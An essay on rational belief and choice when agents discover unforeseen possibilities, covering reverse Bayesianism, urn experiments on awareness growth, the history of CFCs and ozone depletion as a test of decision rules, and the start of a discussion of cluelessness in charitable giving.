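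Suppose he first gives an affair a probability of 0.9 and warm friendship 0.1. He now gives the party a probability of 0.5. If there is a party, he is certain they are warm friends, and if there isn't, he keeps his original probabilities. His probability for an affair is then 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and for warm friendship 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.55. The ratio of affair to friendship falls from 9:1 to 9:11. This seems reasonable, and a rule that required him to stay nine times as confident of the affair would be a bad one.

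A defender could say that "they are having an affair" has become a different proposition now that he has parties in mind, so the ratio between the old propositions hasn't changed. Another defence splits the change into two steps. He first becomes aware that there might be a party, which doesn't affect the ratio, and then learns something else that changes it. Steele and Stefánsson find both moves ad hoc, the second because nothing happens between the two steps for him to learn from. For someone who must decide whether to confront his partner, how we divide up the change makes little difference, since he should act on a ratio of 9 to 11 either way.

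The better defence is to restrict the rule to possibilities that exclude one another. "Party" is compatible with "warm friends", so it can raise the probability of one old possibility and not the other. If the possibilities are instead an affair, a warm friendship without a party, and a party, they get 0.45, 0.05 and 0.5, and the first two are still at 9 to 1. The rule's defenders set things up in roughly this way. In Karni and Vierø's model every new state is incompatible with every old one, Wenmackers and Romeijn consider only rival scientific theories, and Richard Bradley states his version for discoveries inconsistent with what the agent had already considered. Steele and Stefánsson allow that the rule may be right in such settings.

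But I expect problems even there if the discovery is evidence about the other colours. A green marble rules out a red one on the same draw, but it may also remind the agent of a manufacturer whose bags contain almost only red and green marbles. The probability of red should then rise relative to that of blue.

Refinement is a harder case for the restricted rule because no new rival outcome appears. In another of Steele and Stefánsson's cases, someone wonders whether tonight's foreign film will be a thriller or a comedy, and then realises that its language could be easy or difficult. The cinema's owner is simple-minded, so she expects easy language, which she associates with thrillers. Suppose she initially gave each genre a probability of 0.5. If she now gives easy language 0.8, and thinks a thriller has a chance of 0.7 given easy language and 0.2 given difficult language, her probability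 for a thriller becomes (0.8 × 0.7) + (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.6. A referee objected that she should already have inferred this from the owner's character. Steele and Stefánsson reply that she had most of what she needed for the inference but lacked a link, which the new distinction provided.

The film example also counts against a weaker principle they call *awareness rigidity*, which requires the agent's new probabilities, on the supposition that one of her old possibilities is true, to equal her old probabilities. The man in the party case satisfies it if "old possibilities" means the ones without a party. But "thriller" covered both easy and difficult thrillers from the start, so the supposition rules nothing out, and the principle would require the probability to stay at 0.5. They conclude that reverse Bayesianism describes the cases where a discovery is irrelevant to the old possibilities, and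 is not a general requirement of rationality.

### A singer in the shower and a catch-all

Anna Mahtani's counterexamples to Reverse Bayesianism (2021) need no evidential link. In one, you are staying with Bob, who rents a room in his landlord's flat, and you hear singing from the shower. You think the singer is equally likely to be the landlord or Bob. Since Bob is the only tenant you know of, you also give "a tenant is singing" a probability of 0.5. Then you realise there might be another tenant. Under Reverse Bayesianism, "landlord" and "Bob" must stay equally likely, and so must "landlord" and "a tenant". "Bob" and "a tenant" must therefore stay equally likely too, which leaves zero probability that the other tenant is singing.

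The rule must therefore apply to "Bob" or to "a tenant" but not to both, and the old probabilities don't determine which. If it applies to Bob, and the other tenant gets 0.2, Bob and the landlord have 0.4 each. If it applies to tenants, the landlord keeps 0.5 and the two tenants share the rest. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, concludes that awareness grows in two stages. The agent first revises what she takes the possibilities to be, then extends her beliefs to them. On his view, we need a theory of the first stage before a rule like reverse Bayesianism is well defined for the second.

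Chloé de Canson denies that the orthodox theory needs such repairs. She treats all awareness growth as refinement, including the cases that look like expansion. On her view, the agent at the urn should always have included a third outcome, "some other colour", which the discovery of green splits in two. Steele and Stefánsson cite her argument that rationality requires such catch-alls. Suppose the agent gives red, blue and "other" probabilities of 0.54, 0.36 and 0.1. On merely thinking of green, the agent might divide the 0.1 into 0.06 for green and 0.04 for the remaining colours, and leave red and blue unchanged.

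Their main doubt is whether the catch-all has any definite content. "None of the above" means everything outside the list, and an agent would seem to need a grasp of everything there is to understand that. They concede that this argument may prove too much, since people have opinions about plenty of things they cannot spell out. They accept that an agent may have a catch-all and deny only that she must.

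"Some other colour" is about as clear as a catch-all can be, because we know what colours are and what an urn can hold. "Some other consequence of this drug" is much vaguer. Urn experiments therefore provide evidence about surprises that are unusually easy to describe in advance.

### An extra urn poured into the first

In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2020) ran two preregistered experiments to test whether people follow the rule. They predicted that participants would keep the ratios between the probabilities of known outcomes. They also expected participants to leave some probability for unseen outcomes only when nobody had ruled these out, and to leave the same amount after a surprise.

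The first experiment had 344 participants, in Heidelberg and Karlsruhe. An urn held 24 balls marked 80 and 36 marked 190. Each number was a prize in tokens, and each token was worth five cents. Participants did not know the proportions. They watched 20 draws, estimated the probability of each prize, and named the lowest price at which they would sell a draw from the urn. The experimenters then brought out a second urn, which they had kept hidden. It held 15 balls, all marked 15 for some groups and all marked 375 for others. They showed participants one ball, poured all 15 into the first urn, and asked the same questions again.

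The true probabilities went from 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.32 and 0.48, with 0.2 for the new outcome, so keeping the old ratio of 2 to 3 was correct. For each probability a participant stated, the computer drew a random number. If the stated probability was at least that high, she got a bet that paid a prize with the outcome's true probability in the urn. If it was lower, she got a bet that paid the same prize with the random number as its probability. Participants had a reason to be honest, because reporting what they believed always gave them the bet they thought more likely to win.

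Ideally the surprise would have been unannounced and would have affected payment at once, but the experimenters worried that this would amount to deception, so they tested the two features in separate groups. They told some groups that the urn contained "two and only two" prizes, did not warn them that it might change, and applied their first selling price to the original urn. They told the other groups that new balls might be added at any time, and applied their first price to the urn after the surprise.

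The ratio showed no systematic change in three of the four groups. It did in the fourth, where participants were warned and the new prize was 375. In that group, 61 people moved the ratio one way, 29 moved it the other way, and 10 kept it the same. The corrected p-value is 0.043, although according to one passage in the paper the rule survives in this group. The typical shift was small.

Participants kept the ratios more closely on average than individually. Only 68 of 343 kept the ratio exactly, and the rest mostly missed by a little in either direction. All but six changed at least one estimate, so they were not simply repeating their earlier answers. Conference slides for a later version, Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues' *Reverse Bayesianism* (2023), report that estimates fell on average by 0.08 to 0.10 for the smaller prize and 0.11 to 0.14 for the larger. Someone who knew the true proportions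 would have lowered them by 0.08 and 0.12.

The first time they were asked, 327 of the 344 participants gave probabilities that added up to exactly one, leaving none for an unknown outcome. This was correct for those who had been told that there were only two prizes. It is more striking that 182 of the 193 participants in the groups with a warning did the same. But the screen asked only about 80 and 190 and had no box for anything else, so some of them may have thought that their answers had to add up to one.

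The selling prices give some indication of how people feel about an unknown prize, which Karni and Vierø's utility of the unknown is meant to capture. Before the surprise, participants who had been warned asked for about 135 to 138 tokens, compared with 110 for those who had not. Becker and colleagues interpret this as hope outweighing fear, with the caveat that sellers tend to ask more for uncertain prospects anyway. Participants also had little to fear because no ball could cost them money, whereas an undiscovered side effect can leave someone much worse off than receiving nothing.

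### Thirty draws and a box for other colours

In the second experiment, 174 participants at Warwick drew 30 marbles from each of four virtual urns, which each held 100 marbles in two, three or four colours. After every draw, they estimated the number of marbles of each colour they had seen and, in a separate answer box, the total number in colours they had not seen (the catch-all).

None of the nine comparisons of ratios showed a significant change after correction for the number of tests. When a third colour appeared, participants kept exactly the same ratio between the first two in 193 of 427 cases, including 116 in which they left both estimates unchanged. A button that refilled the previous answer made it easy to leave them unchanged. We would also expect this on de Canson's view, since someone who has set marbles aside for unseen colours can take the new colour from that reserve.

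The evidence is weaker for the fourth colour. In the first urn, the confidence interval for the change in one of the ratios runs from −1.27 to 0.04, and the true ratio was about 1.4. The change is not statistically significant, but the interval is too wide to show that people kept the ratio.

When given a box to fill in, participants readily expected unseen colours. Their average estimate for these started high, then fell by about 0.75 marbles with each draw and a further 8.4 for each colour they had found. About a third still expected something new after 30 draws. This could be reasonable, because a colour with a single marble would go unseen in 30 draws 74 per cent of the time, although one with 12 marbles would do so only about 2 per cent of the time. Seeing four colours in the first urn instead of two had no detectable effect on what people expected of later urns.

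The contrast with the first experiment suggests that whether people expect an unknown outcome depends a good deal on whether they are asked about it, but the two experiments differed in too many other ways to establish this.

Becker and colleagues also report a familiar bias, in which people inflate a possibility when they unpack it into parts. When a new colour appeared, the estimate for that colour plus the new estimate for colours still unseen came to 1.23 to 2.32 times the old estimate for unseen colours. They think the two should match. I doubt that the figures show this bias. Suppose a participant thinks it equally likely that the urn holds no marbles of unseen colours or 20, so that her estimate is 10. Drawing a green marble rules out the first possibility, so her total for green and any colours still unseen should double to 20. Any Bayesian who is unsure about the contents will raise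 that total, because drawing a new colour is evidence that the urn held more marbles of unseen colours than she had estimated. Some participants may have raised it too much, but a ratio above one doesn't prove that they did.

### Results that changed between versions

Several findings differ between the working paper and later versions, all of them from the first experiment.

| Finding | 2020 paper | 2023 slides |
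|---|---|---|
| Warned, prize of 375: ratio of 80s to 190s | 61 raised it, 29 lowered it | 61 lowered it, 29 raised it |
| Warned, prize of 15: change in probability for unseen prizes | not significant (corrected p = 0.075) | significant (corrected p = 0.009) |
| Same group: participants whose probability for unseen prizes did not change | 12 of 93 | 73 of 93 |

The later figures look right. The paper subtracts the new ratio from the old, so a positive difference means the ratio fell, but the 2020 labels don't seem to reflect this. The 12 cannot be correct, because 92 people in that group left nothing for unseen prizes before the surprise and 74 left nothing afterwards, so at least 73 must have left nothing both times.

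The description of the surprise changed too. The 2020 paper treats the second urn as reasonably unforeseeable in every group. The revised *Reverse Bayesianism* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2022) calls it foreseeable for those who had a warning, and the new abstract says that people seem unaware beforehand of outcomes they have neither seen nor heard about. Its definition of "unforeseen" covers both outcomes that someone has never considered and outcomes that she has considered and given zero probability. The experiments cannot distinguish these cases, and a participant who heard "two and only two" may well have considered another outcome and given it zero probability.

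### When the whole urn may have changed

Ratios may also stay constant because people don't bother to revisit old estimates. Becker (2023), in *Elicitation of beliefs in light of decision environment changes*, acknowledges that the earlier experiments could not distinguish this explanation from the rule, and registered a follow-up with 241 participants. They drew 40 marbles from each of three urns, knowing that the contents might change after the 30th, 20th or 10th draw. Half also knew that a changed urn would have five equally common colours.

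The published article, *Revising Beliefs in Light of Unforeseen Events* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2025), again reports that people do not systematically depart from the rule when the new world contains elements of the old one. It adds that when the regime can change, people eventually give up their model of the old world for a completely different one. This second result very probably comes from the follow-up, since neither of the first two experiments allowed the old contents to change.

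The experiment counts against complacency, because these participants did revisit their old estimates, but not against reverse Bayesianism. Suppose someone believes that an urn holds 60 red and 30 blue marbles, and then sees enough new colours to think it as likely as not that the urn is now the five-colour one, with 20 of each. Her estimates should be 40 for red and 25 for blue, so the ratio falls from 2 to 1.6, and it will reach 1 if she becomes certain of the change. She had the changed urn in mind from the start, so this is ordinary conditionalisation. The experiment does show how the same green marble can leave the ratio unchanged in one setting and alter it in another, depending on what the agent takes it to indicate.

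### Expecting to learn something you cannot name

An agent who suspects that surprises are coming may want to prepare for them. Steele and Stefánsson have proposed a principle for this, *awareness reflection*, by which her present beliefs should match the beliefs she expects to have after her awareness grows. It extends Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, which concerns ordinary learning. In symbols,

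$$P(A) = \sum_i P(G_i)\,P_i(A)$$

where the G_i are the ways her awareness might develop, including not at all, and P_i(A) is the probability she would then give to A.

The principle is compatible with the counterexamples. If the filmgoer gives a one-third chance to a realisation that would raise "thriller" to 0.7, and otherwise expects it to fall to 0.4, her present 0.5 is right. The ratio will change whatever happens, but on average she expects no change. If she expected it to end up higher on average, she should raise it now.

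In the urn case, the principle has a consequence that favours de Canson. Suppose an agent assigns 0.6 to red and 0.4 to blue, and thinks there is an even chance of a surprise that would lower these to 0.54 and 0.36. Her expected future probabilities are then 0.57 and 0.38. If she obeys the principle, she must lower red and blue to these values today and assign the remaining 0.05 to "something else". An agent who expects her list of outcomes to expand therefore has a reason to include a catch-all already.

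In one respect, an agent can have expectations about what she cannot conceive. The formula uses only the expected effect of a discovery on something she already understands, so she doesn't need to know what the discovery will be. A builder, for example, may have no idea what he will find behind the next wall. But if things he hadn't thought of added an average of a fifth to the cost of his last 20 jobs, he should add a fifth to his next estimate before he starts.

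Without a record, the principle is much less useful. An agent who has no reason to think that surprises will favour red over blue can satisfy it by keeping her current odds. An agent who suspects nothing satisfies it trivially, because she gives no probability to any growth. No agent can apply it to "green" before she has thought of green. She also should not defer to her later beliefs if she expects to reach them badly, for instance if a vivid surprise will frighten her into forgetting everything else.

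In their 2022 article *Transformative Experience, Awareness Growth, and the Limits of Rational Planning*, Steele and Stefánsson apply these ideas to the choices that concern Paul. They argue that someone who faces such a choice, such as whether to become a parent, is best seen as expecting her awareness to grow. She doesn't merely lack knowledge of which outcome will occur; she doesn't know what all the possible outcomes are. (Paul had assumed that the list was complete.)

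A complete plan specifies what the agent will do after each thing she might learn. If she has never thought of green, she can't write an instruction for drawing it, but she can write a coarser one, such as "if anything unexpected turns up, stop and reconsider". She can sometimes work out the value of following that coarser instruction.

Suppose she can buy ten of the tickets now at 5 each, or buy them one at a time later at 5.2. She thinks a ticket is worth 6. She also thinks there is a 0.25 chance that something unexpected will come to light before the first draw. If it does, she would value a ticket at 3 on average, and if not, at 7. (This respects the principle, as 0.75 × 7 + 0.25 × 3 = 6.) Buying now gives an expected gain of 10 × (6 − 5) = 10. If she waits, she gains 10 × (7 − 5.2) = 18 when nothing turns up and buys no tickets when something does, so her expected gain is 0.75 × 18 =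 13.5. She should therefore wait and accept the higher price to keep the option of not buying. Piermont takes this kind of behaviour as a sign that someone expects her awareness to grow.

For the calculation, she needs roughly correct estimates of the chance of a surprise and its average effect, but she doesn't need to know what the surprise would be. If a ticket were worth 5.5 on average after a surprise and about 6.17 without one, she would keep buying in either case, and waiting would gain her only 8.

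If reverse Bayesianism held generally, she could plan in more detail, deciding in advance to assign some probability to whatever new outcome turns up and keep the odds between red and blue the same. The party and film examples show why this plan isn't safe. A discovery may change the odds among the outcomes she had already thought of, and she can't tell beforehand whether it will.

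## Releasing chlorofluorocarbons before their effect on ozone was conceived

Nobody lost money from the surprises in the urn experiments, but chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a family of gases made of carbon, fluorine and chlorine, produced a far more serious surprise. Engineers adopted CFCs around 1930 because they were safer than the gases then used in refrigerators. More than forty years passed before anyone suggested that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. The engineers had looked for harm and found none, which raises the question of whether any other decision rule would have served them better than expected value.

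### From a safe refrigerant to the Montreal Protocol

Refrigerators in the 1920s ran on gases such as ammonia, chloromethane and sulphur dioxide. *Chlorofluorocarbons and Ozone Depletion*, Jacobsen's teaching guide for the American Chemical Society, describes them as effective but dangerous, since exposure could injure or kill people. General Motors, which made Frigidaire refrigerators, asked Thomas Midgley, a mechanical engineer turned chemist, to find a replacement. Midgley's boss, Charles Kettering, listed the requirements in a radio talk, *Twice in a Lifetime*. The new gas must not burn, poison or irritate, and it should not be expensive.

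Midgley's team chose dichlorodifluoromethane, later sold as Freon. According to Kettering's *Biographical Memoir of Thomas Midgley, Jr* (1947), the final toxicity test replaced all the nitrogen in the animals' air with Freon, and the animals were unharmed. The team was lucky that the first of the three or four small batches it could make was harmless, because an impurity in the others killed the animals. Midgley later filled his lungs with the vapour in front of an audience and exhaled it to put out a candle. Production began in December 1930, according to Salem Press. (Accounts differ on when the work began. EBSCO, a reference publisher, puts Kettering's request in early 1930, while NOAA's *Defining the Threat to the Ozone Layer* dates the first compound of this kind to 1928.) In 1947, Kettering still described Freon as "altogether without harmful effects on man or animals".

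By the early 1970s, factories were making nearly a million tons of CFCs a year, for spray cans as well as refrigerators. In 1972 the chemist Sherwood Rowland heard at a conference that practically all of one CFC ever made was still in the air, as James Lovelock's measurements had suggested. Rowland and Mario Molina set out to discover what would eventually happen to it. They calculated that CFCs drift up into the stratosphere over decades, and that ultraviolet light there splits off chlorine atoms. Each atom then attacks ozone:

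$$\mathrm{Cl + O_3 \to ClO + O_2}, \qquad \mathrm{ClO + O \to Cl + O_2}$$

The chlorine comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can start again, so one atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that would otherwise harm living things. Rowland and Molina published their hypothesis in 1974.

Industry called the evidence inconclusive. The US National Academy of Sciences supported the hypothesis in 1976, but in 1982 it suggested that the threat might be smaller than people had thought (Pielke, *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*). In 1985 Joe Farman and his colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40 per cent. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987 (Pollock, *Environmental Economics*), agreeing to halve the production and use of CFCs. They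 later extended this to a complete phase-out.

### The table in 1930

The example below illustrates the engineers' choice for a single household. The dangers are ones the team tested for, but the numbers are invented. Freon scores slightly lower than sulphur dioxide when nothing leaks because it is assumed to cost more.

| What happens | Probability | Sulphur dioxide | Freon |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leak | 0.900 | 10 | 9 |
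| Leak, and Freon is as harmless as the tests indicated | 0.099 | −40 | 8 |
| Leak, and Freon is poisonous after all | 0.001 | −40 | −100 |

Sulphur dioxide has an expected value of 5 and Freon one of about 8.79, so the household should buy Freon. The table includes the possibility that the tests were wrong, which was sensible given fluorine's bad reputation, but it has no row for the destruction of ozone.

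In Savage's scheme, each of the table's three rows should be split in two, according to whether CFCs destroy ozone. Adding a single row would not be quite enough, because the gas reaches the air when the refrigerator is eventually scrapped, even if it never leaks in the kitchen. The harm is also hard to see in a table for one household, since the gas from a single refrigerator does almost no damage. The damage comes from all the refrigerators and spray cans together, so each household's share has to be worked out from the total.

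Even an engineer who had thought of the effect on ozone might have chosen Freon. Its expected advantage is 3.79, so if the probability of ozone damage were 0.01, the harm would have to exceed 379 per household to reverse the choice. By comparison, the harm from a sulphur dioxide leak is only 50. A catch-all outcome would also reverse the choice only if its probability multiplied by its harm exceeded 3.79, and nobody in 1930 had evidence for either number.

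### Rules that need less than expected value

Maximin needs no probabilities, but it still needs a list of outcomes from which to pick the worst. In the table, the worst result is −100 for Freon and −40 for sulphur dioxide, so an engineer following maximin would have kept sulphur dioxide. His unfounded fear of poisoning would have protected the ozone layer by accident. If he had trusted the tests and deleted the last row, Freon's worst result would have been 8 and he would have adopted it, again without considering ozone.

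He could add "something terrible that nobody has thought of" to Freon's column. He would then reject Freon and every other new product, which is the same excessive caution as in Grant and Quiggin's model. If he also added it to sulphur dioxide's column, the two worst outcomes would be equal and maximin would not favour either chemical.

Svetlova and van Elst's 2012 review, *How Is Non-Knowledge Represented in Economic Theory?*, includes a milder rule by Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler. An agent with imprecise probabilities finds the lowest expected value each act could have, and chooses the act for which it is highest. Suppose the chance of a leak lies between 0.05 and 0.2, and the chance that leaked Freon is poisonous lies between 0 and 0.1. The lowest expected value is 0 for sulphur dioxide and 6.64 for Freon, so the rule selects Freon. As with the two medicines, widening the ranges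 would not add the missing outcome, damage to ozone.

Under robust satisficing, an agent sets an acceptable result and picks the option that achieves it across the widest range of scenarios, rather than looking for the best option. If the acceptable result is 4, sulphur dioxide meets that standard only if the chance of a leak is at most 0.12. Freon still meets it when that chance is 0.3, provided the chance that Freon is poisonous is below about 0.145. Testing more of these scenarios would only have made an engineer more confident in Freon.

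A defender of the method can reply that scenarios don't have to specify a cause. The engineer could have asked how the company would cope if it had to stop using Freon within two years, for whatever reason. This seems to me the most useful version of robust satisficing under unawareness, because people can imagine losing a product without imagining why. Asking the question would have shown how much the industry would come to depend on Freon, though not that Freon was dangerous.

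### Warning signs that do not name the harm

A precautionary rule triggered by evidence of a particular harm could have applied to CFCs from 1974 but not in 1930. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a review of hazards from 1896 to 2000, classes the ozone damage before 1974 as a case of ignorance, in which people knew neither the impact nor its probability. It recommends that regulators in these cases use properties such as a chemical's persistence to predict potential harm.

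Persistence is relevant because it affects how much of a substance builds up. If factories release R tons of a gas each year and a molecule survives for τ years on average, the amount in the air S changes according to

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = R - \frac{S}{\tau}$$

and eventually levels off at Rτ. At a million tons a year, a gas that lasts one year levels off at a million tons, and one that lasts a century at a hundred million. Ten years after releases stop, almost none of the short-lived gas is left, but about 90 per cent of the long-lived gas is. If a gas does any harm that grows with its concentration, persistence makes the harm larger and harder to end. Nobody has to know what the harm is to work this out.

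Midgley's team knew that Freon was very stable. They reasonably counted this as evidence that it was safe to use in a kitchen, because a gas that hardly reacts with anything is unlikely to burn or damage the lungs. But its stability was also a warning about what would happen outdoors, since such a gas can persist in the atmosphere for a long time after it leaks.

Scale was a much weaker signal in 1930. Midgley believed that the few bottles he obtained of antimony trifluoride, a raw material for Freon, were probably the entire American supply. A rule based on scale would not have stopped him, and would have been useful only if somebody had applied it again as production grew. It would also have required instruments to measure ozone. According to the World Meteorological Organization, ozone observations in the 1920s were isolated, and systematic measurement came decades later.

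Irreversibility is the third possible trigger. In *How Montreal Protocol Applied Precautionary Principle* (2021), the environmental advocacy institute IGSD ties precaution to changes that people cannot undo on a human timescale, such as extinctions and persistent pollution. An engineer in 1930 could have seen that nobody can collect a gas once it has mixed into the atmosphere. But irreversible releases do not always cause irreversible damage. The European Commission (2016) credits the Montreal Protocol with helping to reverse the ozone problem, although much of the gas remains in the air.

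The main objection to all three triggers is that they also flag harmless products. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 1,000 new substances would do serious harm if made in bulk. A trigger flags 9 of these, along with 99 of the 990 harmless ones. If regulators ban everything flagged, the bans are worthwhile only if the average net harm prevented per harmful product is more than 11 times the average benefit lost per harmless one. The European Environment Agency accepts that too much precaution sacrifices innovations and lines of research. A ban on Freon would also have left families with refrigerators that used sulphur dioxide.

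The result is very different if the trigger leads to monitoring instead of a ban. If tracking where a product goes costs 1 per cent of its benefit, monitoring all 108 substances costs 1.08 times the benefit of one product. If monitoring leads regulators to stop the 9 harmful ones in time, it is worth the cost even if each would have done net harm equal to only 0.12 of a typical product's benefit.

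That proviso is hard to meet, because it is hard to monitor for an effect nobody has conceived. People can measure whether a substance is accumulating, though, and the history gives some support for doing so. Once Rowland learned that the gas was still in the air, he and Molina needed less than two years to work out what it would do there. Somebody could perhaps have asked the same question ten years earlier if manufacturers had been obliged to account for their product after it was thrown away.

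### Choosing a larger menu

Monitoring is useful only if people can still act on what they find. After 1974, critics of the ozone-depletion hypothesis argued that spray cans could do without CFCs, but that refrigerators and air conditioners had no obvious alternative. That argument would have been weaker if industry had kept a second refrigerant in development. The European Environment Agency likewise recommends varied and adaptable technologies, and gives CFCs as an example of a technological monopoly.

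The economist David Kreps gave the preference for keeping options open a formal treatment in 1979. In his model, which Svetlova and van Elst describe, a person first chooses a menu and later chooses one item from it. Kreps assumed that:

1. A menu is never worse than a smaller menu it contains.
2. If adding some items to a menu makes no difference to the person, adding them still makes no difference after the menu has grown in other ways.

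If salad adds nothing to a menu of soup, for instance, it adds nothing to a menu of soup and curry. Kreps proved that a person whose ranking of menus satisfies both conditions chooses as if she maximised

$$V(x) = \sum_{s \in S} \max_{b \in x} U(b,s)$$

where x is a menu, b is an item on it, s is one of the tastes she might turn out to have, and U(b,s) is the value of the item if she has that taste. She expects to pick the best item for whichever taste she has on the day.

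Suppose a woman has to choose a caterer a month before a lunch. In one mood she would value soup at 6 and curry at 2, and in another she would value soup at 3 and curry at 5. A caterer who offers only soup scores 6 + 3 = 9, one who offers only curry scores 2 + 5 = 7, and one who offers both scores 6 + 5 = 11. She therefore chooses the larger menu. If the first mood were the only possible one, soup alone and the full menu would both score 6, and she would be indifferent. Her strict preference for the larger menu thus reveals that she allows for more than one later taste, even if she cannot say what would change her mind. (The scores only rank the menus, so the difference of 2 does not measure how much she would pay.)

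In 1992 Kreps interpreted the set S as a model of unforeseen contingencies, which he had not done explicitly in 1979. On this interpretation, if a person prefers to keep her options open, an observer can infer that she expects something she has not described. One weakness is that many different sets S fit the same choices. In 2001 Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini narrowed down the possible sets by letting the menus contain lotteries. They also allowed for people who prefer a smaller menu, as a dieter might prefer a restaurant without desserts.

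It is doubtful whether this represents unawareness. The formula assumes that the woman has a complete list of her possible later tastes, which someone facing unforeseen contingencies lacks. Dekel and his colleagues claimed only that she acts "as if" she had one. Larry Epstein and colleagues objected in 2007 that a person who distrusts her list may want to hedge, for instance by tossing a coin between options, and that this conflicts with an axiom behind the 2001 model. In one of their alternative models, she expects her view to be still incomplete when she chooses from the menu. That fits the CFC case well, since governments had to act in 1987 without knowing everything the gas would do.

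Kreps's theorem describes people who want flexibility, but it does not determine how much flexibility the engineers should have wanted. To work that out, they would have needed to estimate how often industries have to abandon a successful product. Suppose there was a 0.05 chance that Freon would have to be abandoned, and that a second refrigerant would then save 100. Keeping one in development would be worth up to 5, whatever the reason for abandoning Freon.

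They would also have had to consider which options a release removes. After a few tons of CFCs escape, the atmosphere is still almost free of them, but after decades of mass production nobody can return it to that state for another century. Expanding production slowly therefore keeps more options open, although it also leaves more households with poisonous refrigerants in the meantime.

### Refining one's values before acting

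An agent who expects to learn more about what she wants can keep her options open. She may also be able to learn more before she acts. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) proves that doing so has positive expected value under certain conditions.

They give the example of an arborist and a baker who find a rare orange and quarrel over how to divide it. On reflection, the arborist realises he mainly wants the seeds, and the baker realises she mainly wants the rind. "Divide the orange" covered several acts that the pair had not distinguished, and one of these, giving him the seeds and her the rind, is better for both than an ordinary split.

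The theorem for a single agent concerns the act A that she currently thinks best. She considers splitting it into two finer versions, which she would value at u₁ and u₂. Let q be the probability, given that she does A, that it would take the first form. London and Mohseni assume that:

1. Her present value for A equals the value she expects it to have after reflection, so U₀(A) = E[qu₁ + (1 − q)u₂]. (This is a counterpart for values of awareness reflection.)
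2. She thinks there is some chance that the two versions differ in value, and she does not expect to rule either out.
3. She will be able to choose either version.
4. Reflection costs nothing.

It follows that

$$E[\max(u_1,u_2)] > U_0(A)$$

because the larger of two unequal numbers is always greater than an average that gives some weight to both. Before reflecting she can choose only the average, and afterwards she can choose the better version.

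Suppose an engineer values "sell Freon" at 6, then thinks of two versions: selling it only in sealed refrigerators and selling it for every use. He gives each version a weight of one half, and thinks reflection is equally likely to lead him to value them at 8 and 4 or both at 6. The average is 6 either way, but because he can choose the better version after reflecting, he expects to get 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 6 = 7. Reflection is therefore worth 1 to him, and he should act at once if he values the time and effort it would take at more than that. London and Mohseni show that when each further round of reflection takes the same time and effort but brings a smaller expected gain, he should continue until the next gain would be worth less than the time and effort.

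The third assumption determines how much of this applies to CFCs. The engineer can choose between sealed refrigerators and spray cans, but not whether Freon destroys ozone, which depends on the chemistry of the stratosphere. Noticing that Freon might destroy ozone would benefit him only if it made some other act look better. The theorem does not imply that reflection will uncover unknown facts.

Reflection might still have led the team to ask where the gas would go. The specification required a gas that was not toxic, and the team tested whether animals could breathe it. Without knowing anything about ozone, they could have distinguished "safe for people in the room" from "safe after it leaves the room". This distinction is easy to pick out now, but in 1930 it was one of many they could have drawn, and most of the others would not have led to anything useful.

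London and Mohseni also consider an agent who has two values and no agreed way to trade them off. Suppose Freon is better for safety at home and another refrigerant is better for the air. Dividing "use Freon" into more specific acts may reveal one that is best on both counts, perhaps using it in a sealed machine from which a mechanic recovers the gas. London and Mohseni prove only that this has some chance of happening if the agent's beliefs allow for it.

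The main theorem measures the gain by the values the agent will hold after reflection, so it cannot show that those values are better than her old ones. London and Mohseni also exclude cases where an experience transforms the agent's preferences, as in Paul's account of parenthood. They deal only with existing commitments that the agent makes more precise.

### Judging the choice with hindsight

The history of Freon shows that people can test a product honestly, weigh the results correctly and still miss its most important effect, but it does not show that adopting Freon in 1930 was a mistake. Sulphur dioxide was a known danger in people's homes, and the damage to ozone came after decades of growing Freon use, in spray cans as well as refrigerators. Someone who had known all the consequences might well have adopted Freon for refrigerators and restricted it later. There is a stronger case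 against letting production reach a million tons a year without finding out where the gas went.

The Montreal Protocol is also weak evidence about how to handle outcomes that nobody has thought of. After Rowland and Molina published their hypothesis in 1974, governments knew what the harm would be and disagreed about its probability and size, which expected-value maximisation can represent as ordinary uncertainty. Some unawareness remained, because the hypothesis had not identified Antarctica as the place where ozone would collapse. In 1975 Veerabhadran Ramanathan warned that CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases (*The Precautionary Principle and the Environment*, 2021), so the table from 1930 had lacked at least two major effects, ozone loss and warming.

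The outcome also depended on luck. Rowland happened to hear a talk that interested him. Farman, whose team found the ozone hole, wrote in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone* that an end was in sight "by good fortune rather than good judgement". If the discovery had taken longer, the decisions made in 1930 would have looked much worse, even though the engineers would have known the same amount when they made them.

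CFCs are famous because they did harm. A stable gas that factories released for fifty years without ill effect would get little attention, so well-known cases exaggerate how often new things turn out badly. The proposed triggers have a related problem, because people who already knew about CFCs chose them. CFCs are part of the reason persistence is on the list, so we should expect that trigger to flag them. A fairer test would take every chemical in mass production in, say, 1950, sort them by persistence using only what chemists knew then, and count how many in each group later caused serious harm.

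## Choosing charities by their effects on the whole future

A test like that is possible because chemists can look back after seventy years and count the harm. A donor has no such record if she wants her money to do the most good for everyone it ever affects, including people and animals living ten thousand years from now. Suppose she is choosing between a charity that hands out mosquito nets and one that removes cataracts. She has decent evidence about what each does over the next few years. But she is an *impartial altruist*, meaning she gives a benefit the same weight whoever receives it and whenever it comes, so she can't ignore later effects just because they are remote. Many of these effects have never occurred to her, and she can describe others only vaguely.

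### Effects that cancel and effects that don't

The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that people have almost no idea which of their acts will have the best consequences overall. He imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, who turns out to be an ancestor of Hitler. Ordinary acts can have equally far-reaching effects, because they change who is born. A donation alters when some people meet and when they conceive. The children they have alter other people's lives, and after enough generations the whole population is different. The benefits a donor can foresee are a tiny part of the donation's total effects. Lenman took this to be a serious problem for consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends on its consequences.

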